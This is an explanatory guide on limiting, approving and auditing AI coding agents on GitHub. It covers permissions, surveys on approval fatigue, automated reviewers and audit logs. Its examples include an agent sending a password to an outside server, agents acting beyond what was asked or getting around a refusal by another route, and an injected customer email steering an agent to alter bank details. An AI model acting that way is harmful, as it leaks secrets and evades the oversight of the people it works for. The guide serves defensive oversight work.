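GitHub also advises companies to review the default permissions of the GITHUB_TOKEN. These defaults affect the setup steps that prepare Copilot's machine, not the token that Copilot uses during its session. Developers can override them in the setup file, so a company that sets a read-only default should also require code-owner review for that file.

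### Questions for the vendor

Most of these questions are for GitHub if the agent runs there, but the vendor has to answer them if it runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor's answers can differ between products with the same name.

**Where is our code processed, and how long is it kept?** OpenAI says that Codex's cloud version works in a hosted container with a copy of the code, and that storage location and retention follow the customer's ChatGPT Enterprise policies. It promises zero data retention for the command-line tool and the editor extension. A customer who wants the same for the cloud version should ask about it specifically, including logs and saved environments, which may remain after the main copy of the code is deleted.

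A customer should check who holds the private key that gives an agent access to its repositories, and who can delete that key. This can depend on how the customer connects. For companies with their own GitHub Enterprise address, OpenAI tells the administrator to create a GitHub App and upload its private key to ChatGPT. OpenAI then holds the key, but the customer owns the app and can delete the key without waiting for OpenAI. With a shared app like CodeRabbit's, only the vendor can delete the key. A customer should also ask whether the vendor's staff can use the key and whether the machines that run customers' code can read it.

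**How do we revoke access?** Revoking access often takes several steps. GitHub explains that uninstalling an app ends its access to that organisation, but the app may still act for the same people in other accounts until they withdraw their authorisation. For Claude's workflow tool, Anthropic tells customers to delete the workflow files and the stored secret, and to uninstall the app if no other Claude feature uses it. Deleting the secret doesn't cancel the key it held, so someone also has to delete the key in Anthropic's console. The company should write down these steps before it needs them and name someone with the rights to carry out each one.

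**How soon will you tell us about a breach?** OpenAI's setup guide covers encryption and retention but gives no deadline for reporting a breach, so customers have to look in their contracts. The wording matters as much as the deadline. After a researcher obtained the key to CodeRabbit's app, the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. A promise to report only confirmed theft might not have covered that case. A better clause would require notice whenever an unauthorised person could have used a credential for the customer's repositories, so that the customer could suspend the app while the vendor investigates.

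A vendor may reasonably decline to describe its security in detail, but if it can't say who holds the keys, the customer can't judge the risk and should not connect private code.

### Running a trial

OpenAI advises universities to keep their first rollout of Codex small and to allow only the repositories they need. Limiting access this way is harder with partner agents on GitHub because they share Copilot's repository list. A company can instead copy a few repositories into a separate test organisation and turn on the new agent only there. The copies should not contain real secrets.

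The trial should include ordinary tasks and some deliberate attempts to exceed the agent's limits:

- Someone with read-only access asks the agent to change code.
- A developer asks it to read a private repository outside the trial.
- A developer asks it to edit its own instruction file, then tries to merge the change without the code owners' approval.
- A developer asks it to contact an address that the firewall should block.
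- An owner withdraws the agent's access while it is working.

If the agent declines a request, the tester doesn't know whether the permissions would have stopped the agent. The tester needs to see GitHub reject the request or the firewall issue a warning. After the owner withdraws access, the company should time how long the agent can still read or push code, because some tokens last an hour.

GitHub's enterprise page of agent sessions shows only the last 24 hours, so the company should save the results each day and note every task that fails for lack of access. If most of the planned work fails without permissions the company has already refused, it should treat that as the trial's result and not grant them just to keep the project going.

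A company that ends the trial has to turn off the new agent separately. According to GitHub, switching off Copilot doesn't switch off Claude or Codex, because each has its own policy.

### Setting a renewal date

GitHub advises owners to review installed apps periodically but doesn't suggest an interval. Its installation instructions don't include an expiry date for apps, so access continues until someone removes it. By default, an organisation accepts fine-grained tokens that last up to 366 days, according to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*. A stricter policy blocks members' longer-lived tokens from the organisation but doesn't revoke them.

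OpenAI's *Access tokens* warns that a long-lived Codex token can stay active after the work it was for has changed. The same can happen to any agent's access, so the safest rule is to set a renewal date and switch the agent off then unless a named person asks to keep it. Six months seems a sensible time until the first renewal, since GitHub changes its settings often. The review should happen sooner if the app asks for more permissions, a private repository becomes public, or the vendor reports a breach.

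### An invented company with 60 repositories

The company and findings in this example are invented. The company has 60 repositories, of which 8 are public, 5 are private and hold deployment code, and 47 are private and don't. Copilot's cloud agent is already on. One team wants a second agent, hosted by GitHub, for 10 of those 47 repositories.

| Step | Finding | Decision | Repositories open to the second agent if enabled |
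|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing access | Copilot can work in all 60 repositories. One token can change deployment code, and its owner doesn't know what it is for. | Stop until the token is gone. Block classic tokens and let only owners install apps. | 60 |
| 2. Effective permissions | The second agent would share Copilot's list. | Take the 5 deployment repositories off the list, so Copilot loses them too. | 55 |
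| 3. Preparation | Every repository shares an Agents secret for downloading private packages. | Withhold the secret from the public repositories. Require code-owner review for agent files. | 55 |
| 4. Vendor questions | Contracts with customers bar new suppliers from handling the code in 3 private repositories. The vendor's terms give no deadline for reporting a breach. | Take the 3 repositories off the list. Wait until the vendor agrees to a 48-hour deadline. | 52 |
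| 5. Trial | In a test organisation with 3 copied repositories, the agent reaches an internal server from one of the company's own machines. | Stop, move to GitHub's machines and repeat the test, which the agent now fails to get past. | 52 |
| 6. Renewal | The team's manager agrees to be responsible. | Enable the agent for six months. | 52 |

The company argued longest about the 8 public repositories, where strangers can write issues. It kept them on the list because each session can read only its own repository, whose code is already public, and because the private package token is no longer available there. None of them has an MCP server that connects to private data. GitHub doesn't offer Copilot's automations in public repositories, so a person has to start each session. If a team later wants to connect one of them to an internal database, the company will have to take the repository off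 the list or refuse the connection.

The second agent still gets access to 42 repositories that nobody requested. The company could have avoided this by creating its own app and installing it on only the 10 repositories it needed. But it would then have had to guard the app's key and build its own firewall, and it decided that a small team was more likely to get those wrong. At the renewal, it will check where people have used the agent. If they have used it only in the original 10 repositories, and the company has by then hired someone who can maintain the app, creating its own app will be the better choice.

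## Do human approval and code review keep agents within bounds?

Even after a careful setup, an agent usually has some access its current task doesn't need, and companies often rely on people to stop it from misusing that access. People can check the agent at two points. In action approval, someone allows or refuses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, before the agent takes it. In code review, someone reads the change the agent has written. A company can do one well and the other badly.

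### A clean change after a harmful action

Suppose a developer runs an agent on a laptop to fix the invoice dates for Australian customers. The project folder contains a settings file with the password to the live billing system. While looking for the fault, the agent asks to run a command that would send the contents of this file to an outside server. The developer has already approved 30 commands that afternoon and approves this one too. The agent then corrects the time zone in one line of code, and the tests pass.

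The pull request shows only that line. A colleague reads it carefully, finds nothing wrong and approves it. But the password has already left the company, and rejecting the pull request would not undo the leak.

Not every agent asks for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files unless developers turned the prompts off. On many plans, a model now checks its actions by default. When Claude and Codex run on GitHub, no one watches each command, so keeping them within bounds depends mostly on the limits GitHub enforces during a session.

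### A survey of 203 developers

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) examined whether developers who review code carefully are equally careful about an agent's actions. The researchers recruited people who already used coding agents, first through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

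The survey received 583 submissions, of which the researchers kept 203. They removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, duplication and failed attention checks, including five from respondents that identified themselves as bots. They removed another 251 that were completed in under 13 minutes, because the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. They excluded seven more after checking suspicious answers by hand.

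The respondents reported how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action this way. So did 67% of the less careful reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How carefully a developer reviews code therefore does little to predict how they handle permission requests.

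The 61% includes anyone who often gave quick approval to just one of the seven kinds of action, and quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, harmless command. The rates for each kind of action are more informative. Of all respondents, 36% often gave quick approval for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, and 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files. Quick approval for reading secrets is worrying because a secret that an agent has read may never appear in the code.

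Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some developers may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each request, but the survey can't establish the cause.

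The respondents were volunteers, and 64% lived in the United States, so the sample is not representative of developers in general. Their answers were self-reported, and nobody checked what they had approved. The 61% is good evidence that developers can have one habit without the other, but it doesn't show how common this is across the profession.

### How practitioners read permission requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

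| Answer | Share of the 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves them by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checks the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Is more willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |

The last two answers can conflict. A request to open a password file is read-only but involves sensitive data. Someone skimming it may notice that the access is read-only and miss which file the agent would open. Respondents were most alert to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which 76.6% checked more carefully.

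People stopped reading what they approved partly to save time. One interviewee said clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another described approving code without reading it when a delivery was due in three hours.

Even a carefully considered permission may not match what the person wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project. The agent changed others too, which its permissions allowed. After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and took a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. Refusing one command doesn't stop an agent from getting the same result another way, but removing a credential that every way requires would.

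These findings also come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the researchers recruited partly through professional contacts and online communities. But the results match the larger survey's finding that many people approve requests without reading them closely.

### Standing rules, case-by-case approval and automated review

A company might try to reduce careless approvals by having people set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with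 a travel budget.

Yan compared three ways of deciding what the assistant could do:

| | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The person decides on every action | A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the person | The person sets "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
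| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because participants rarely used them to decide requests in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to decide during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, a person had approved 133. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

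Participants' clearest missed opportunity to block overreach was in access to private information. Every such action in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never". The others' decision to keep the option open was understandable, since they didn't know which actions the tasks would require. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions in total.

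In this experiment, the automated reviewer was better at flagging overreach than its overall result suggests. It sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them.

The difference between standing rules and case-by-case approval was statistically significant, but the difference from automated review was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, although the original participants alone gave a similar result. Participants risked no real money or data, and developers might judge technical requests better than these participants judged everyday ones.

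The experiment still suggests how a company should write rules for coding agents. An "ask" rule for production passwords leaves the decision to a developer who may be busy. If no task needs those passwords, a "never" rule is safer, and keeping them off the machine is safer still.

### Letting a model approve the safe requests

Vendors have begun to use models to handle routine requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its individual and Team plans, though Enterprise customers still have to turn it on. In this mode, a model checks Claude Code's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most prompts are probably for safe commands.

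The website Hyrax reported that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's model caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because auto mode makes its product more convenient, but the decline in attention fits what practitioners say about themselves.

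The model still missed 116 dangerous commands. If one of those would have exposed a company's signing key, the 89% would not make up for the harm. Automated review works well in place of prompts that nobody reads, but it is not a good reason to give an agent more access.

People may be more useful when they check an agent's plan before it starts. Hyrax reported that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. Many of those plan rejections may concern software design rather than security. But if an agent asked to fix a date plans to change the billing database, a reviewer can notice that more easily than one suspicious command among fifty.

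GitHub offers a similar choice for Copilot on developers' machines. In October, GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in its command-line tool, desktop app and Visual Studio Code. A model evaluates each request to run a command, access a file path or open a web address. Requests that it classifies as clearly safe proceed automatically, and the developer decides on the rest. An enterprise administrator can block only the "Allow All" mode or block assisted permissions as well.

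In Yan's experiment, participants with automated review saw ten requests instead of 18 but blocked slightly less overreach, so the results don't support the idea that fewer prompts encourage people to read the ones that remain. Fewer interruptions can also mean more code to review. Anthropic found that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, though the most active developers may have been the first to adopt it.

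### Who may approve an agent's pull request

On GitHub, a person has to merge an agent's pull request. If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked for the pull request doesn't count toward them, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so someone else has to approve it.

A company may require one approval for every change so that no developer can alter the payment code alone. Without GitHub's restriction, a developer could ask Claude for a change, approve it as if a colleague had written it, and merge it. Ordinary automation had already created a similar loophole. In 2022, GitHub added a setting to prevent people from using GitHub Actions to supply the approval that should have come from another user (GitHub, 2022).

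The restriction helps only if the repository requires approvals. Otherwise, Ana can review and merge Claude's work herself. GitHub also needs a record of who requested the work. It has one for sessions on its own platform, but if the company uses a vendor's separate app with an installation token, GitHub may record only the app as the author. Ana might then be able to approve a change she requested. A company can check this during a trial by having the requester try to approve a test pull request.

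The second reviewer also no longer has to be a person. Since September, Copilot has been able to submit approvals that count toward a repository's required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can allow it across an organisation or in selected repositories, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve. Copilot's approval lapses if someone pushes new commits.

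In August, GitHub (2026) also extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots. GitHub does not appear to have excluded agents' work from the approval feature, so Ana could probably ask Claude for a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without a colleague looking at it. That may be acceptable for a spelling correction in the documentation, but for payment code it would defeat the purpose of requiring a second approval.

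Anthropic offers its own system in public beta. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve. A company can use it to tighten its rules, for instance by requiring two people for billing code. But the policy can also let changes through with less review than its author expects:

- The author of a pull request can count as one of the required people, so a rule that asks for one person may not require anyone else.
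- If a rule asks for no people, a bot's pull request can merge without anyone having looked at it.
- Claude's approval can satisfy GitHub's own requirement for one approval.
- Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because a rule that permits its approval doesn't start a code review.

The check also blocks nothing unless the company makes it required on GitHub. Once the organisation has met the setup requirements, anyone who can merge the policy file into the main branch can turn the system on, so the file needs the same code-owner protection as an agent's instruction files.

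### Review when there are many pull requests

A required approval doesn't show how much of the change the reviewer read. Suppose a team of ten developers merges 50 pull requests a week and spends 20 minutes reviewing each one. That takes about 17 hours, or 1 hour 40 minutes per developer. If agents raise the number to 150, 20-minute reviews would take 50 hours, or five hours per developer. The team could instead cut each review to under seven minutes and spend no more time than before, and GitHub would still record the required approvals.

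In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Fifty-five percent found large changes difficult to review.

Pull request records provide similar evidence. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research by Gao and others that found pull requests co-written by AI were merged faster and received fewer comments and reviews than human-only ones. Some of the AI co-written changes may have been simpler, so the comparison doesn't prove that reviewers were careless.

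Independent approval is still worth requiring because it prevents one developer, or someone who has stolen that developer's account, from merging a harmful change alone, provided the reviewer actually reads it. When agents submit many changes, a company should reserve careful review for those that could do the most damage, such as changes to payments, sign-in and deployment. It could let Copilot approve routine documentation and require two people to approve deployment scripts. It could also ask agents for smaller pull requests, or limit how many they may have open at once. If reviewers still can't keep up, slowing the agents down is better than accepting approvals from people who don't have time to read the changes properly.

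### What GitHub's automatic scans catch

Automatic checks can take some of the work off reviewers. Each of the three scans that GitHub has run on Claude's and Codex's code since June 2026 covers a different kind of fault:

- **CodeQL** analyses the code for security weaknesses. In the invoice project, it might find that text typed by a customer could alter a database query.
- **The dependency check** looks for reported malware and for vulnerabilities rated High or Critical in newly added libraries, so a newly published malicious library or a vulnerability with a lower rating can get through.
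- **Secret scanning** looks for passwords, keys and tokens in the code. It could stop an agent from leaving a billing key in a test file.

If a scan finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing the pull request. GitHub said in June that these checks had prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since their launch for Copilot in October 2025. It didn't say how many problems the checks had missed or how much code they had scanned, so the number doesn't show how reliable they are. But the checks need no extra security licence, and fatigue doesn't affect them as it does human reviewers.

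None of the three scans can detect when an agent accesses more than it should, because they examine the code it produces, not what it read or contacted. Secret scanning would find the billing password if the agent had copied it into the code, but not if the agent had sent it to an outside server and then written a clean fix. An unrequested change to the payroll code could also pass all three scans if the new code were secure.

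| What the agent does | Could action approval stop it? | Could the scans catch it? | Could code review catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a password into the code | Yes, if the request shows the edit | Yes, if secret scanning recognises the password | Yes |
| Adds a library with reported malware | Yes, if it asks before installing the library | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer looks up the library |
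| Changes payroll code without being asked | Yes, if the request names the file | Not if the new code is secure | Yes |
| Reads a private file the task doesn't need | Yes, if it asks first | No | No |
| Sends a secret to an outside server | Yes, if it asks first | No | No |

Of these checks, only action approval could help with the last two, and it depends on a person or a model recognising the danger in time. When an agent runs without approval prompts, a reviewer who wants to know what it read has to check its session records as well as the code.

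## Can an organisation tell afterwards what each agent did?

Session records are part of an agent's audit trail, meaning the records from which an organisation can establish who or what did which action, when, and on whose request. If the bank details printed on a company's invoices suddenly change, its investigators will want to know:

- Which agent made the change, and which version of the model did it use?
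- Who asked for the work?
- Which credential did the agent use?
- What did it read, including any text from outsiders?
- What did it change, and which outside systems did it contact?
- Who approved the change?

The company can answer most of these questions about an agent that runs on GitHub's servers, provided it looks soon enough. If the agent runs on a laptop with a developer's credentials, the company may learn little more than what changed and who merged it.

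### The records GitHub keeps

GitHub's audit log lists events such as opening a pull request or changing a setting. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each agent event has a field marking the actor as an AI agent and another naming the person who initiated it. If the event came from an agent session, it also has the session's ID. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes a separate event that records when a session starts, finishes or fails.

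Copilot cloud agent's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as the co-author. Since March 2026, each commit message has also linked to the session log (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). The agent has signed its commits since April, so GitHub marks them "Verified" to show that Copilot made them and nobody has altered them (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026).

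The session log is the best record of what the agent read, because it shows Copilot's reasoning and the tools it used. Anyone with access to the repository can see cloud agent sessions by default, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. Users can archive these sessions but not delete them.

When an app acts for a person through a user access token, the audit log names the person as the actor. Only the "programmatic_access_type" field, with the value "GitHub App user-to-server token", shows that an app was involved, so someone who reads only the actor's name would think the developer did the work by hand. The value doesn't identify the app, so a company with several such apps needs other evidence to tell them apart.

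| Record | How long it lasts | Does it cover Claude and Codex? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log events | 180 days | Yes, under the names of their apps |
| Git events, such as downloading or pushing code | Seven days | GitHub doesn't mention them separately |
| Enterprise list of agent sessions | 24 hours | Yes |
| Session logs | For Copilot, the life of the account, according to Microsoft | They have sessions, but GitHub doesn't appear to say how long it keeps the logs |
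| Co-author, signature and log link on commits | As long as the commit exists | Documented only for Copilot |

### Checking the records for Claude and Codex

GitHub's page on the risks of its Copilot agent lists signed commits, named co-authors and log links as protections. The protections GitHub extends to Claude and Codex may include these three, but GitHub describes them only for Copilot. A company can check whether they apply by asking each agent for a small change and inspecting the commit. If the commit has no log link, an investigator will have to find the session through the audit log, which keeps the event for only 180 days.

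The model version an agent used may be harder to establish. People can choose a model for each Claude or Codex task or leave the choice on "Auto", and the audit fields that GitHub documents for agents don't include the model. If a company later learns that one model was unusually easy to manipulate, it may not be able to list the changes that model made.

Investigators also need to search for the right names. The filter suggested in GitHub's guide, "actor:Copilot", may miss agent actions logged under "anthropic code agent" or "openai code agent". Neither name appears in the list of installed apps, so an owner who checks that list for an unfamiliar name from the log will find nothing and could reasonably suspect an intruder or a deleted app. The company should record both names, and the date it enabled each agent, where its investigators will find them.

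### Reading leaves less evidence than changing

A change to a repository leaves a commit, which lasts as long as the repository's history, but reading the code leaves much less of a record. GitHub logs repository downloads as Git events but deletes these events after seven days, according to its *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. An older GitHub guide, *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*, adds that the web view of the log omits Git events, so an administrator has to export or stream them.

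A Git event is of limited use for finding out which files an agent read. When an agent downloads a repository, it usually copies all the files at once, so GitHub has no record of which ones it opened afterwards. An agent can also read files through GitHub's API, but the company will have a record of those requests only if it turned on logging in advance.

A company that discovers a leak after two weeks may know exactly what an agent changed but no longer have a server record of what it downloaded. The company can keep these records by streaming the audit log to its own storage, but it has to set this up before the incident.

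### When an agent looks like a developer

When an agent on a laptop uses the developer's own credential, the only sign of the agent may be a line in the commit message naming it as co-author. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool has added such a line by default since February, but users can change or disable it (Vaughan, 2026). Claude Code's users can also replace its attribution with any text. Because the line is ordinary text, a person could also add it to a commit that no agent touched.

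Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured how many commits an investigator would miss by searching only for an agent's own account. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a collection of public repositories from October 2025. A search for its bot account found only 28,154 of these (3.3%), and they identified the rest from text in the commit messages. The true total must be higher, because neither method finds a commit without a marker.

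A commit's style is a poor substitute for a record of who or what made it. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the markers that identified agents from commits in 1,226 repositories and tested whether software could still identify the agents' commits. Agents made 5.9% of the commits. Only about a third of the commits that the best detector flagged were agents' work, although some of those labelled as human may have come from an undisclosed agent. Most of the signal came from the size of the change and the length of the message. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had 73 words and people's had 10, so a developer could probably hide an agent's involvement by asking it for shorter messages.

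It is easier to work out which agent wrote a pull request that is already known to be an agent's. *AgenTag* (2026) scored 0.96 out of 1 at this on 33,580 agent-written pull requests, relying mainly on how the agents described their changes. This could help a company that knows an agent was involved but has lost the record of which one. It would not justify accusing a developer of secretly using an agent.

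### Agents on developers' machines

GitHub's audit log doesn't include the prompts people send to Copilot locally, as Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* points out, so the conversation may exist only on the user's laptop. Visual Studio Code can copy session histories to GitHub, but this is off by default. Turning it on doesn't help an investigator much, because administrators can't access the copies and users can delete them, according to VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history*.

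Since July, some enterprises have been able to collect records of agent activity directly. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls from the cloud agents, Copilot's command-line tool and several code editors. The feed is available only to enterprises that manage their employees' GitHub accounts or store their data in a chosen region. An enterprise can also request the records through an API, but only for the last 48 hours.

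GitHub truncates any record in the feed that is larger than one megabyte. The fields it documents include the user but not the repository or the agent session, so an investigator may have to find those details in the text of the prompts.

A company can also have Copilot's software on each machine report to the company's own monitoring system. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* explains how to record the Copilot account, the computer's user account and the machine's name without collecting any prompts. This is a sensible minimum for most companies. The fuller settings can capture source code, file contents and commands, so the company's code could also leak from the monitoring system. All of these settings are off by default.

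Neither feature appears to cover a vendor's own tools, such as Claude Code. A company that allows those tools has to set up logging for each one, or it won't know what they read.

### Logging in Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps more detailed records than an ordinary laptop session, because the agent has to go through separate components to reach the internet, the language model and its tools. Each component keeps a log:

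| Place | What GitHub records | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Each domain requested, whether the firewall allowed it, and which rule applied | Whether the agent tried to contact an unexpected address |
| Model proxy | Details of each request to the model, including the amount of text processed | When the agent consulted the model, and how heavily |
| Tool gateway | Each tool call and whether it succeeded | What data the agent asked for |
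| Agent's container | Sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables | Whether something looked for credentials |

The firewall, proxy and gateway run outside the agent's container, so an outsider who controls the agent should not be able to rewrite their logs. According to GitHub's *Artifacts*, each run also saves the prompt, the AI engine's configuration, a copy of the firewall's policy and a list of items the workflow created. The saved policy is useful because the rules may have changed since the incident.

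An investigator usually needs more than one of these logs. In a leak like GitLost's, the firewall log would probably look normal, because the private text left through a permitted GitHub comment. The gateway log should show the agent reading a private repository, and the list of created items should include the comment. GitHub's compact usage summary leaves out the content of tool calls, so a company that keeps only the summary may be unable to tell which repository the agent read.

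GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* describes a command that turns a run's logs into a report. The command can also compare a suspicious run with an ordinary one and list any new domains, changes in what the firewall allowed, and differences in tool use. The logs are stored as workflow artifacts, which expire, so an organisation should copy them as soon as it suspects a problem.

### One incident with two kinds of credential

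Suppose a company finds on 14 March that its invoices show a stranger's bank account. The change entered the invoices repository on 2 March, after an employee called Ana pasted a customer's email into an issue and an agent followed the email's request to update the account number. Ben approved the pull request. So far, the company knows only that the account is wrong and that Ben's approval is on the pull request.

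In the first version, the agent used Tom's classic personal access token, which it shared with a review tool, a nightly script and two colleagues' agents. The audit log names Tom as the actor and includes a hash of the token, a fixed string computed from the token that doesn't reveal it. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains how to search for every event with the same hash. This search finds the pull request, but also everything the other tools did with Tom's token.

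Events can also include a "user agent" field describing the program that made the request, but this may not narrow the search much, because a program can put any text in that field and both colleagues use the same agent. The Git events expired on 9 March, and Tom's token could open all 300 of the company's repositories, so the company has to assume that whoever steered the agent could have read any of them. Tom was on holiday on 2 March, which suggests that someone else started the agent but doesn't show who.

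In the second version, Ana assigned the issue to Claude on GitHub. The company had confirmed in its trial that Claude's events have the same fields as Copilot's. The audit log lists Claude's app as the actor, Ana as the person it acted for, and the session's ID. The session log shows the issue, including the customer's email, and the files that Claude opened.

| Question | Shared personal token | Separate agent identity on GitHub |
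|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | One of several tools | Claude, though perhaps not which model |
| For whom? | Unknown, although the log names Tom | Ana |
| With which credential? | Tom's token | One issued to Claude's app |
| On what input? | Unknown, unless a laptop still has the conversation | The issue, with the customer's email |
| What did it read? | Possibly any of 300 repositories | The files in the session log, all from the invoices repository |
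| What did it change? | The account number | The account number |
| Who approved it? | Ben | Ben |

The company can answer the last two questions in both versions, because they depend on the pull request. In the second, it can also warn Ana about pasted emails, stop suspecting Tom and leave the other 299 repositories out of its investigation.

The separate identity explains only part of this difference. It shows which agent acted and for whom, but the input and the list of files come from GitHub's session log. If Claude had run on Anthropic's servers through a separate app, the company would have had to ask Anthropic for that record. Customers should therefore find out in advance how long a vendor keeps session logs and whether they can export them.

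### Revoking an agent's access

Before revoking access, a company should spend a few minutes saving evidence. It needs to export the last seven days of Git events, copy any workflow logs and note the hash of each token it is about to delete. If an intruder is still active, the company should revoke access first.

To disable Claude in the second version, an owner first has to stop any running sessions. GitHub explains that stopping a session keeps the commits the agent has already pushed, so someone also has to close Claude's open pull requests, or a colleague may merge one later. The owner then switches Claude off in the Copilot settings. Copilot, Codex and the developers can continue working.

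In the first version, deleting Tom's token stops every tool that shares it, including the nightly script. The company may therefore hesitate, and any delay gives the agent more time.

In both versions, the agent may have another way in:

| If the company misses... | What keeps working |
|---|---|
| An SSH key on a laptop | Downloading and pushing code as that developer |
| A refresh token for an app that is still installed | Getting new user access tokens, for months |
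| An app's private key | Creating installation tokens wherever the app is installed |
| The vendor's separate app | Its access to the repositories chosen for it |
| A password in an MCP server's settings | Access to the database or service behind it, even with no access to GitHub |
| A local agent in Visual Studio Code | Anything it can do with the developer's login, because GitHub's switch doesn't cover it |

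The company can check its work by searching the audit log for new events with the deleted token's hash or the name of the agent's app. This search won't reveal a forgotten SSH key, because the key has a different hash and its events appear under the developer's name. Git events can show which key someone used, as GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) describes. The company should therefore export these events again within a week and ask each developer about any unfamiliar key.
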